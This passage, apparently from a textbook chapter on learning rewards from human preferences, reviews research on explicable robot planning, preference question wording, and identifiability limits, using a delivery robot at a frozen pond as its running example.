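
*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* contains no experiments with people, and the frozen pond example shows why they are needed. Recordings of a safe crossing and of the drive over sand both end at the customer's door, so $V^H$ cancels out, and bootstrapped return predicts that even a customer who fears the ice will usually choose the crossing. But a customer who attributes the safe crossing to luck will judge the decision to cross, and choose the sand. This customer chooses by cumulative advantage and has mistaken beliefs, which is the one case where none of the three learners is sure to find the right reward.

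Bootstrapped return can therefore account for people's mistakes about what happens after a clip, but not for their mistakes about the risks the robot took during it. Dandekar and colleagues' driving study doesn't show which kind of mistake is more common, because people who chose the careful clips after seeing a crash may have either worried about what the fast car would do next or thought it had been lucky so far.

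People may not have one fixed way of choosing. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change which score people use without changing the reward. They used the delivery van again and taught everyone the true rules. When they showed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, answers moved clearly towards the score shown. This isn't possible in practice, because a robot that could calculate the scores would already know the reward. Training people to work out one of the scores themselves also worked, but in a new game with a spaceship, the training carried over only for partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret was too tiring, and note that people's untrained answers were already closer to regret.

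The simplest change was to the wording of the question. One group saw "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about outcomes moved answers towards partial return ($p < 0.05$), while asking about decision-making had no significant effect. Each group had only nine people, and the test compared individual answers, so the $p$-value probably overstates the evidence.

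In a further experiment, the van could enter tunnels that took it to a random exit, so a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage them to consider both the rewards in the clip and where the van ended up. A score that combines the two is the same as bootstrapped return for a person whose expectations are correct. The answers moved only slightly towards this score, and the change wasn't significant, but they moved significantly towards regret, which the researchers hadn't intended.

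Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave bootstrapped return with mistaken expectations to future work. Testing it would require people who share a goal but have different beliefs, as in the trial with Elfie and the cliffs. It would also require pairs of finished clips, some with the same ending and some with different endings. If beliefs affected people's choices only when the endings differed, that would support bootstrapped return.

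Even if people do choose this way, the robot learns only part of their model of the robot. $V^H$ shows where a person expects things to go well or badly, but not whether they expect this because of the dynamics or the policy they think the robot will follow. A low value for the edge of the pond could mean the customer thinks that the ice is slippery or that the robot will turn round and go home.

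Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that robots could ask several kinds of question and combine the answers. For example, people who judge outcomes can tell a robot that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while people who judge decisions can tell it not to buy a ticket. To learn what people expect of it, a robot can also ask them directly which of two clips better matches their expectations.

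## A reward function that encodes what people expect

Suppose a customer watches two recordings of the delivery robot, one where it crosses the frozen pond and one where it drives round over the sand. The customer might say they prefer the crossing, because the parcel arrived sooner and nothing went wrong, but may well say they expected the robot to take the sand.

In *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), Gong and Zhang have the robot use answers to the question about expectations to learn a surrogate reward, $u^H$, which is high for behaviour that the person expects. The robot adds this to the reward its designers wrote and looks for the policy that maximises the total. It only has to predict what would surprise the person, so it never works out what they believe about its tyres or how much they like sand. The method assumes that the person watches without taking part.

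### Comparing what happens with what the person expects

The early planning methods scored one plan at a time. When outcomes are uncertain, a single policy can lead to many different trajectories, so Gong and Zhang compare the probabilities of whole trajectories instead. Let $p_R(\tau)$ be the probability that the robot produces trajectory $\tau$, and $p^H(\tau)$ the probability that the person gives to it:

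$$p_R(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t), \qquad p^H(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t T^H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi^H(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Both share the distribution $\rho$ over starting states. The robot follows the policy $\pi$, while the person expects the policy $\pi^H$, which results from $r^H$ and $T^H$ through noisily rational choice. The robot looks for the policy that maximises

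$$\mathbb{E}_{p_R}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_R \,\|\, p^H\bigr).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0 if every trajectory happens exactly as often as the person expects. The constant $\lambda$, called the reconciliation factor, sets how much return the robot gives up to behave as the person expects.

The divergence averages over what the robot does, so doing something unexpected counts for more than failing to do something expected. Suppose a person expects a robot to turn left on 80 per cent of trips and right on the rest, and both turns always work. A robot that always turns left has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.8) = 0.22$, and one that always turns right has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.2) = 1.61$. Only a robot that also turns left on 80 per cent of trips has a divergence of 0. Gong and Zhang intend this, because they want a trajectory to lower the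 score if it happens either more or less often than the person expects.

The measure does not account for how similar two trajectories are. For the drone in a heavy wind, the zigzag scores better than the wide curve only if the observer's model assigns it a higher probability. If the observer considers both almost impossible, both score very poorly, even though the zigzag is nearly what the observer expected. Gong and Zhang regard similarity as equally important and leave it to future work.

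### One function instead of two

To maximise the objective directly, the robot would need both $T^H$ and $\pi^H$. But when the divergence is written out, the starting states cancel and the rest becomes a sum over steps:

$$-D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_R \,\|\, p^H\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_{p_R}\sum_t \bigl[\log T^H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) + \log \pi^H(a_t\mid s_t) - \log T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\bigr].$$

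The robot knows its own policy and can estimate $T$ from experience. The two terms that depend on the person appear only as a sum, so that sum is all the robot has to learn:

$$u^H = \log T^H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) + \log \pi^H(a_t\mid s_t).$$

This is the logarithm of the probability that the person gives to a whole step: that the robot takes this action, and that the action has this result. With a finite number of possible steps, one that the person is certain of scores 0 and every other step scores less. Averaged over the robot's own behaviour, $-\log T$ and $-\log \pi$ are the entropies of its dynamics and its policy. The objective becomes

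$$\mathbb{E}_{p_R}\sum_t \gamma^t\Bigl[r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\bigl(u^H(s_t,a_t) + H(T) + H(\pi)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty as in query selection, but with natural logarithms, so a fair coin toss scores 0.69 instead of 1.

Gong and Zhang apply the discount $\gamma$ to all the terms so that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise the total. The divergence has no discount, so this is an approximation, and it gives later surprises less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a surprise after 20 steps counts 12 per cent as much as one at the start.

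To learn $u^H$, the robot shows people pairs of trajectory segments and asks which one better matches what they expect. It fits $u^H$ to their answers with the Bradley–Terry formula. It repeats the same steps as other preference-based methods, but also uses its experience to improve its estimate of $T$. After each update of $u^H$, it recalculates the rewards for its stored experience. It improves its policy with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm.

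### How far the robot goes to avoid a surprise

The frozen pond shows how $\lambda$ works if each route counts as a single action and the entropy terms are left aside for the moment. Suppose a customer expects the sand route with probability 0.8 and believes that it is safe. They expect the ice route with probability 0.2 and believe that the robot has a 50 per cent chance of slipping on it. The scores for a drive over the sand and a safe crossing are then

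$$u^H(\text{sand}) = \ln(0.8 \times 1) = -0.22, \qquad u^H(\text{ice}) = \ln(0.2 \times 0.5) = -2.30.$$

The crossing gets a low score because the customer doesn't expect the robot to try it and doesn't expect it to succeed. The robot's total reward is $93 - 0.22\lambda$ for the sand and $97 - 2.30\lambda$ for the ice. The sand has the higher total once $\lambda$ exceeds $4/2.08$, or about 1.9.

Now suppose the sand has become soft enough to trap the robot, so that route returns −50. The customer doesn't know this, so $u^H$ stays the same. The robot would lose 147 by doing what the customer expects, and it chooses the sand only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 71. With $\lambda = 2$, the robot takes the sand when it would lose 4 by doing so, and the ice when the sand would trap it. But the objective doesn't limit the loss, so with $\lambda = 100$ the robot would drive into the soft sand.

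### The two entropy terms

With the policy's entropy included, the robot no longer picks one route every time. The best policy takes the routes with odds of

$$\frac{\pi(\text{sand})}{\pi(\text{ice})} = \frac{0.8 \times 1}{0.2 \times 0.5}\, e^{(93-97)/\lambda} = 8\,e^{-4/\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 1.92$ the robot takes each route half the time, and at $\lambda = 10$ it takes the sand on 84 per cent of trips. However large $\lambda$ becomes, the robot still crosses the ice about once in nine trips, because the customer considers a safe crossing possible and the divergence rewards the robot for matching that expectation. But a customer who gives the sand a probability of 80 per cent may just be unsure what the robot will do, and might find it easier to get used to a robot that always takes the same route.

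Gong and Zhang instead justify this term on the grounds that some randomness makes a policy more robust. They call the entropy of the dynamics "environment entropy" and regard it as the more distinctive feature of their method. In their view, it encourages the robot to prefer unpredictable surroundings. Where the robot's actions make little difference to what happens, its trajectory is more likely to match the person's expectations even if its policy doesn't.

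That describes environment entropy on its own. Combined with $u^H$ it has a more modest effect, because the terms for the dynamics add up to

$$\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\log T^H(s'\mid s,a) + H(T) = -D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(T \,\|\, T^H\bigr),$$

which is never above 0. Suppose gusts push a drone left or right with equal probability, and the observer knows it. Each gust lowers $u^H$ by 0.69 and environment entropy adds 0.69 back, so the drone scores the same as in still air. If the observer expected still air, the drone would score less. Environment entropy therefore stops the robot from avoiding unpredictable places that the person understands, but doesn't give it a reason to seek them out. Gong and Zhang's explanation fits better when people can see where a robot goes but not which actions it takes, since different actions with the same result then look alike.

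### How exact the surrogate is

Gong and Zhang claim that $u^H$ contains exactly the information about the person that the robot needs. The derivation supports this in principle, but the function the robot learns differs from the one in the derivation in several ways.

The learned function takes only the state and action as inputs, while $\log T^H$ also depends on the next state. This makes no difference if each action has only one real outcome, as when the delivery robot never slips. If outcomes vary, $u^H(s,a)$ has to be an average over them. Suppose the robot slips on 10 per cent of crossings, but an overconfident customer puts the chance at 1 per cent. A safe crossing then scores −0.01 for the dynamics and a slip scores −4.61, so the correct average is −0.47. But if the robot fits one number to the customer's choices between clips of these crossings and a clip that scores 0, it gets −0.21.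 The fitted number understates rare but serious surprises because a slip can't change the customer's answer much more than a moderate surprise would. Adding the next state, which the clips already show, as an input would solve the problem.

The proof that $u^H$ is unique is also hard to apply in practice. As with other learned rewards, comparisons between clips of equal length can't rule out a constant added to every step. Gong and Zhang rule it out by requiring one function to explain trajectories of all lengths, including single steps. The robot would then have to ask people to compare short clips with long ones. The formula almost always makes the long clip less expected, because ten steps with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of only 0.11, but people are unlikely to find a clip less expected just because it lasts longer.

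The scale of $u^H$ depends on how consistently people answer. The formula predicts that a person who considers one clip four times as likely as another will choose it 80 per cent of the time. If they choose it 95 per cent of the time, the robot will infer that they consider it 19 times as likely.

Gong and Zhang acknowledge that finding the unique function would require fitting all pairs of trajectories, which isn't feasible, so they normalise the learned rewards instead. This is common in reinforcement learning, but it means $u^H$ no longer consists of log-probabilities. If normalisation halves $u^H$, each gust lowers the drone's reward by 0.35 while environment entropy still adds 0.69, so the drone does gain by flying where it is windy. If normalisation centres the rewards on zero, the steps that people find most normal get positive rewards. Suppose a step on sand scores 1 after normalisation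 and $\lambda = 2$. After the usual penalty of 1 per step, the delivery robot gains 1 for every step on sand, so it would maximise its reward by never arriving. Driving in circles would soon surprise the customer, but the robot can only learn that if it asks about clips that show it. Normalisation also changes the effect of a given value of $\lambda$, so designers have to tune $\lambda$ for each task.

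### Pits, ice and sand in simulation

Gong and Zhang tested the method on four navigation tasks with simulated people. The robot moved around a 7 × 7 area, choosing its speed and direction, with small random errors in every move. It gained 100 for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a pit. The simulated people had the same reward as the robot but were wrong about the dynamics. In two tasks, they believed the robot was more likely to fall when near the pit. In the other two, the robot could reach the goal over ice or sand, and they believed it would slip on the ice and cope easily with the sand. In reality, it moved well on ice, while the sand trapped it in one task and only slowed it in the other.

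Three other methods served for comparison. Soft actor-critic used only the task reward. The preference-learning method of Christiano and colleagues used only the answers about expectations. Policy shaping learned one policy from each source and multiplied their action probabilities. Each cell in the table gives the average return over 100 runs, followed by the explicability score:

| Task | Explicable policy search | Task reward only | Expectations only | Policy shaping |
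|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit, one way past | 95.5 / 94.9 | 97.5 / 92.6 | 74.5 / 73.0 | 93.9 / 89.2 |
| Pit, two ways past | 94.1 / 92.1 | 95.7 / 91.0 | 23.3 / 20.9 | 95.6 / 90.7 |
| Ice or sand that traps | 96.8 / 94.7 | 94.5 / 91.9 | −50.8 / −50.8 | −178.8 / −181.5 |
| Ice or sand that slows | 92.4 / 92.2 | 93.3 / 90.8 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 90.1 / 90.1 |

The new method had the highest explicability score in every task and lost at most two points of return. In the pit tasks it found a compromise, a detour wider than the shortest path, which neither the task reward nor the expectations alone would have produced. It crossed the sand when this was only slow, but chose the ice when the sand would have trapped it. In the task with the trap, its return was even higher than that of the method that maximised only return, so that method can't have found the best policy.

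The explicability scores are hard to interpret. Gong and Zhang report that they calculated them from the negative divergence, which can't be above 0. Yet most of the scores are around 90, and all are within five points of the return. The scores must measure something else, perhaps the return in the simulated person's model. The robot's paths are clearer evidence than the scores. Gong and Zhang also point out that the method that used only the task reward scored well because the simulated beliefs weren't very far from the truth.

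Policy shaping failed badly when the two sources disagreed. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, multiplying the probabilities gives equal results and the robot chooses at random. Adding a reward instead avoids this problem because it accounts for how much the choice of action affects the reward from each source.

The method that used only expectations did poorly everywhere. Gong and Zhang think this is because it is hard to learn from answers about tasks where the main reward comes at the end. They found that their own surrogate rewards were also very uncertain. So the learned $u^H$ is far from the exact function in the derivation. It works as an addition to a reliable task reward but would be a poor replacement for one.

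Gong describes two further tests in the dissertation. When the simulated people had correct beliefs, the method found the same behaviour as soft actor-critic and perhaps learned it slightly faster. When Gong varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 3, the paths moved gradually from the robot's best route towards the expected one. For the main results, Gong and Zhang tuned $\lambda$ by hand for each task, to values between 2.0 and 2.8. The contrast between the two sand tasks would be more convincing if both had used the same value, though the range is narrow.

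### Braking on a sleety road

For a test with real people, Gong and Zhang chose a situation in which many drivers might be wrong about the dynamics. A self-driving car in a simulator follows another car on a motorway, and the car in front suddenly slows down. Braking is enough on a dry road but not on a sleety one, where it is better to change lanes.

Fifteen people took part in training through an online platform, and 14 passed a check confirming that they didn't favour a collision. They rated the importance of four aspects of driving from 1 to 5. Distance to the car in front rated highest at 4.57, followed by staying in lane (3.78), average speed (3.42) and speed relative to other cars (3.28). These ratings became the weights in the task reward. Participants then saw how the car brakes in normal conditions. After learning that the road was now sleety, they chose which of several clips best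 matched their expectations, and 12 of the 14 chose one in which the car still slowed down effectively.

Gong and Zhang attribute this to availability bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely familiar events are. They may be right, but the participants had just watched the car brake well, and "sleety" could mean anything from wet to nearly frozen. The method requires only that participants' expectations differ from the simulator, and the answers show that they did. Because the researchers chose how slippery the simulated road was, the answers don't show that people are wrong about real sleet.

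The participants then compared pairs of clips, and the researchers trained three cars. The one that used only the task reward changed lanes immediately. The one that used only people's answers braked in its lane and came dangerously close to the car in front. The car with the combined reward, with $\lambda = 2.0$, braked first and then changed lanes. New participants, who knew that the road was sleety, watched all three and rated each from 1 to 10:

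| Car | Average rating | Standard deviation | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes, then changes lanes (combined) | 7.6 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Changes lanes at once (task reward only) | 5.0 | 2.3 | 11.9 |
| Brakes in its lane (answers only) | 5.9 | 2.2 | 9.6 |

An analysis of variance found a significant difference among the three cars ($p = 0.037$). The paper reports 11 valid raters and the dissertation 15, but the published statistics fit 11. The test treats the 33 ratings as coming from 33 different people, although the same 11 people rated all three cars. A test for repeated ratings would account for some people rating everything generously, and its $p$-value could be lower or higher.

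The paper reports no comparisons between individual cars. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations, again treating the ratings as independent, suggests that the combined car's lead over the car that changed lanes at once is unlikely to be due to chance ($p \approx 0.01$), while its lead over the car that only braked is less certain ($p \approx 0.09$). The study is therefore reasonable evidence that people disliked the sudden lane change, and weaker evidence that adding the task reward made the car more popular than one that only followed people's answers.

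It is less clear that the ratings measure expectations. The method requires training participants to choose the behaviour they expected, but Gong writes that they chose the one they preferred, from pairs the researchers had selected by hand. The raters also judged how good the driving was, and braking before changing lanes may look like good driving. Gong and Zhang argue that if the raters had known how poorly the car brakes on sleet, they would have favoured the immediate lane change, because it did best on the importance ratings. But a sudden swerve on a slippery road worries many drivers for good reason, and a weighted sum of four ratings can't show how much it worries them.

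### Putting a floor under the robot's return

With a weighted sum, only the choice of $\lambda$ prevents the robot from doing something dangerous because people expect it. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) replaces the weight with a limit. In the paper's example, a robot has to hand someone a box, and the person expects it to put the box down close by, next to a cup. This is safe if the cup is empty, but if it is full of water, the robot might knock it over and cause an electric shock. The person may not have noticed whether the cup is full.

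Their method takes $M_R^H$ as given, from an expert or from earlier learning, and assumes that the observer is perfectly rational. Behaviour is then more expected the higher its return in $M_R^H$. Write $V^\pi_M(s)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ in model $M$, and $V^*_M(s)$ for the best possible return. The robot solves

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{M_R^H}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{M_R}(s) \ge \delta\, V^{*}_{M_R}(s) \ \text{for every state } s,$$

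where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The best return at the frozen pond is 97. With $\delta = 0.95$ the robot needs at least 92.15, so it can take the sand for 93. With $\delta = 0.97$ it needs 94.09 and has to cross the ice. If the sand traps the robot, no value of $\delta$ allows it to go there.

Designers may find $\delta$ easier to choose than $\lambda$ because it is a share of the robot's best return. In one cliff world, the best path is worth 94 and the longest safe detour is worth 90, so Hanni and colleagues suggest starting with $90/94$, or about 0.957. But the rule only makes sense if returns are positive. If a robot's best return were −10, a $\delta$ of 0.9 would require a return of at least −9, which no policy can reach.

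The limit applies from every state, and each detour uses up some of the allowed loss. A detour in one place can therefore rule out a detour elsewhere, and there may be several safe policies, none of them best from every starting point. Hanni and colleagues first remove any action that would break the limit even if the robot acted perfectly afterwards. Their exact method then starts from the robot's best policy, replaces one action at a time with one that is no better, and abandons a line of changes once it breaks the limit. They prove that this finds all the policies they are looking for. A faster method makes only changes that improve the return in $M_R^H$ and stops at a single policy.

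A cliff world with 16 states in which the robot has to choose an action has over four billion policies. With $\delta = 0.90$, the exact method evaluated about 149,000 of them in 90 minutes and found three solutions, while the faster method evaluated 19 in less than a second. For larger problems, Hanni and colleagues group similar states and make the robot choose the same action throughout each group. This preserves the guarantees only if the grouping suits the task.

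The solutions are often sensible compromises. In a cave with a monster and two gold coins, the robot's best policy collects both coins but passes right beside the monster. The observer thinks the robot's moves are unreliable and expects it to keep well away and collect only one coin. With $\delta = 0.90$, the robot collected both coins but took a longer path that kept it further from the monster.

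In one test, a real robot had to bring a napkin to a dining table where a vase restricted its arm. The user expected the napkin beside her plate, but the easiest option was to leave it next to the vase, further away. The robot put the napkin beside the plate both with $\delta = 0.85$, when it drove round to her side, and with $\delta = 0.80$, when it moved the vase first. The researchers wrote the user's model themselves and report no ratings from people, so these tests show that the planning works but not that anyone found the behaviour more natural.

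A floor under the average return doesn't rule out accidents. Suppose a shortcut is worth 97 if all goes well but carries a 9 per cent risk of a crash that costs 100. On average it is worth 88, which is enough when the best safe route is worth 97 and $\delta = 0.90$. In *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (2025), Hanni and colleagues therefore add separate limits on safety costs:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t u^H(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to a minimum return and a maximum for each safety cost.}$$

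If each crash counted as 1 and the average could be at most 0.01, the robot could no longer take the shortcut. It could still crash occasionally, because the limit applies only to the average.

This version takes $u^H$ as given but doesn't need $M_R^H$, so the robot can use it after asking people which clips they expect. It also leaves out both entropy terms, so the robot no longer varies its route just because the customer is unsure which one it will take. But without the environment entropy term, the robot has a reason to avoid unpredictable places even if the person knows what they are like. The drone would lose 0.69 for every gust that the observer fully expected.

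Neither limit depends on the estimate of what the person expects. If the robot has learned a poor $u^H$ from too few answers, it may choose a route that looks odd to the customer, but the route still has to meet the designer's requirements for return and safety.

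## What feedback alone cannot settle

A robot can't learn from a surrogate reward why the sand route looks normal to a customer, so it can't determine whether telling the customer about its tyres would help. Feedback identifies an explanation if every other explanation predicts a different probability for at least one answer.

### Three customers who give the same answers

Suppose a customer at the frozen pond believes that the robot slips with probability $p$, that a slip costs $c$, and that a drive over sand brings a bonus of $b$. The customer then values sand over ice by

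$$(93 + b) - (97 - pc) = pc + b - 4.$$

Many combinations of belief and reward make this difference 46. The table shows three of them and, for $\beta = 0.1$, how often each customer would choose the first option in three comparisons:

| | Expects a slip | Likes sand | Has a fragile parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of a slip ($p$) | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Cost of a slip ($c$) | 100 | 100 | 500 |
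| Bonus for sand ($b$) | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Sand or ice? | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Sand or an equally long gravel road? | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| A delivery with a slip or no delivery? | 60% | 60% | 0% |

The customers give the same answers about sand and ice, but the other two comparisons distinguish them. In one, nobody expects a slip on gravel, so only the bonus for sand can affect the choice. In the other, the customer compares a robot that certainly slips on the ice but still delivers the parcel, for a return of $97 - c$, with one that drives seven steps on gravel and never arrives, for a return of −7. The customer doesn't have to predict anything, so only the cost of a slip matters.

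Once the robot knows $b$, $c$, $\beta$ and the customer's other rewards, it can work out $p$ from the choice between sand and ice. Extreme answers are imprecise. The owner of the fragile parcel almost never accepts a slip, which shows that $c$ is large but not that it is 500.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal what people want

All three customers choose noisily rationally, and the robot knows this. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a learner can infer without such knowledge. In the paper, a "planner" is everything that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including biases and false beliefs. A planner $P$ and a reward function $R$ are compatible with a person's policy $\pi$ if $P(R) = \pi$. The paper assumes that the learner knows the environment and what the person does in every state.

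Even then, any reward function is possible, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces $\pi$ anyway. If a customer always sends the robot over the sand, these explanations all fit:

- The customer has no wishes at all and always chooses sand.
- Whatever the customer does earns them a reward of 1, and they always choose the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Whatever the customer does costs them 1, and they always choose the worst action.

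A robot that believed the last explanation would cross the ice to please the customer. Whatever policy a robot follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss across all policies and reward functions.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help when simplicity means low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given description. A program that produces a compatible planner and reward function can also produce the person's behaviour with one more short step, which applies the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A program that produces the behaviour needs only a few extra lines of code to produce any of the three explanations in the list, so all three are about as simple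 as an explanation can be.

The true explanation is probably longer, because it would have to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture, and their whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make the true explanation the shortest. They don't need the conjecture to show that simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. If a planner and a reward function fit someone's behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the negative of the reward, and the reversal adds almost nothing to the program's length.

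"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a learner can't infer what people want from their behaviour alone. It also needs "normative assumptions" about what they want or how rational they are. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants.

### When the robot knows how people plan

Gong and Zhang reply that the impossibility result concerns learners who don't know how people plan. This is a good answer to the strangest explanations, because a robot that assumes noisily rational choice can rule out a customer who ignores their own wishes or always picks the worst option. But Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner to include a person's beliefs. GeReL, Gong and Zhang's method for estimating $r^H$ and $T^H$ from ratings, fixes the rule that turns beliefs and rewards into choices but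 not the beliefs themselves. The three customers at the pond follow the same rule with the same $\beta$, and their choices between sand and ice still look identical.

An example in an appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper goes further. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two missing tens. The odds are against this, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the odds, that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he does. She is rational in both cases, yet the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Knowing how someone plans is therefore not enough to tell whether they want an outcome or its opposite.

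The appendix suggests watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. As with the question about a slip that is certain to happen, she then has nothing to guess, so her choice depends only on what she wants. The Alignment Theorem relies on a similar idea, using trajectories with the same ending to cancel out beliefs about the future. So Gong and Zhang are right that the problem can have a solution once the robot knows how people plan, but the robot also needs to ask the right questions. GeReL has people rate randomly generated demonstrations, and random generation may not produce those questions.

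### Learning people's biases from data

A robot could try to learn how a person plans instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this with simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That isn't enough by itself, because someone who always picks the worst option is also consistent. They therefore also assumed either that the robot knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

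The planner is a value iteration network, a neural network that imitates the step-by-step calculation of how good each state is. If the rewards for some tasks are known, the robot trains the planner on those tasks, then infers the other rewards by adjusting them to fit the trained planner. Otherwise, it trains the planner to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

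The tests used random 14 × 14 grids and 8,000 demonstrations. There were six kinds of demonstrator, each with and without random noise in its choices. One was optimal, two were drawn to quick rewards, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged how reliably their moves worked. The table shows how much of the best possible reward the robot could collect by planning with the reward it had learned:

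| Method | Average of all 12 | Underconfident, no noise | Overconfident, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal choices | 67.0% | 88.0% | 7.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann choices | 79.7% | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 86.3% |
| Learn both, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one. The version in the last row learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted but was very good at predicting what they would do. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from an optimal planner. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe, a model can predict people well and still be wrong about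 what they want. Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that a learned reward is right.

Shah and colleagues are cautious about their method because its network only approximates good planning. When they replaced the network with an exact calculation, the score for the optimal demonstrator without noise rose from about 87 to 98 per cent. They conclude that the accuracy lost through approximation far outweighs the benefit of learning biases. But their full results are more favourable to learning. When the same demonstrator's choices were noisy, the exact method scored 9 per cent, and its average over all 12 was only 72 per cent.

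The test is also too easy to show how well the method handles false beliefs. The robot can score highly by finding the most valuable square, and even a demonstrator who misjudges the risks usually goes there. The exact method ignored false beliefs and still scored over 97 per cent for both demonstrators who had them, when their choices weren't noisy. On the frozen pond, the customer's fear changes which route they choose, so ignoring it would do more harm.

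### How much errors in the model of a person matter

A model of how people choose will never be exactly right, so we need to know how much its errors affect the learned reward. If a robot wrongly assumes the customer knows it never slips, it will mistake each percentage point of slipping the customer expects for a bonus of 1 for sand. This error hardly matters at 1 per cent but matters a lot at 50.

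Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether small errors in a robot's model of a person always have small effects on the reward it infers. The person behaves according to a policy $\pi^*$, but the robot assumes a slightly different policy $\tilde\pi$. Both depend on reward parameters $\theta$, whose true value is $\theta^*$. The robot chooses the parameters $\tilde\theta$ that make the recorded actions most probable under $\tilde\pi$.

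In the worst case, a tiny error in the robot's model of a person can ruin the reward it infers. For any recorded set of continuous actions, Hong and colleagues can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the assumed model by as little as they like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This person has an unusual preference for exactly the recorded actions. For example, they might often turn a steering wheel by 12.3 degrees but have no such preference for 12.2 or 12.4. The range of unusual actions is so narrow that the person's overall behavior almost matches the model, but all the robot's data come from that range. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, which seems fair, since the bias has to match the data exactly.

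They also give a condition under which small errors stay small, called strong log-concavity. Plotted against the reward parameters, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, by at least some amount $c$. This means that if raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The expected reward error then has a limit:

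$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*))\bigr].$$

With unlimited data, the robot's loss at the true parameters exceeds its minimum by at most the divergence on the right. Because of the curvature, the loss rises by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance from the minimum, so the true parameters can't be far from it. Some sensible policies don't meet the condition. In one 3 × 3 grid, for example, going up is the best move when the parameter is low or high, but not when it is in between.

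For false beliefs about dynamics, the divergence has a limit of its own:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\Delta_P$ is the largest sum, for any one state and action, of the absolute differences between the believed and assumed probabilities of each outcome. The bound guarantees that the error disappears as the assumed beliefs approach the real ones, but it is very loose. With four actions, rewards of up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, it allows a divergence of 8 when a slip probability is wrong by only half a percentage point. If someone picks two routes equally often and the robot expects a split of 90 to 10, the divergence is only 0.51.

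The experiments are more encouraging. In three small grids, moves went in the wrong direction 30 per cent of the time, but the simulated demonstrators thought this happened less often, so they headed past lava for a distant goal when a nearer stopping place would have been safer. The error in the learned value of the goal grew gradually as the demonstrators' beliefs became less accurate. Results were similar in Lunar Lander when the simulated player misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft.

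Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained one policy to imitate them all. They then changed the robot's assumed model step by step from nearly optimal play to this policy, and the robot's estimate of the landing pad's location became more accurate. However, every step moved the model directly towards the right one. Researchers who improve a model of real people don't know what the right model is, and correcting one bias might make the effect of another worse.

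The theory also assumes that the right parameters are identifiable. This is reasonable for studying one problem at a time, but it excludes cases like that of the three customers at the pond.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

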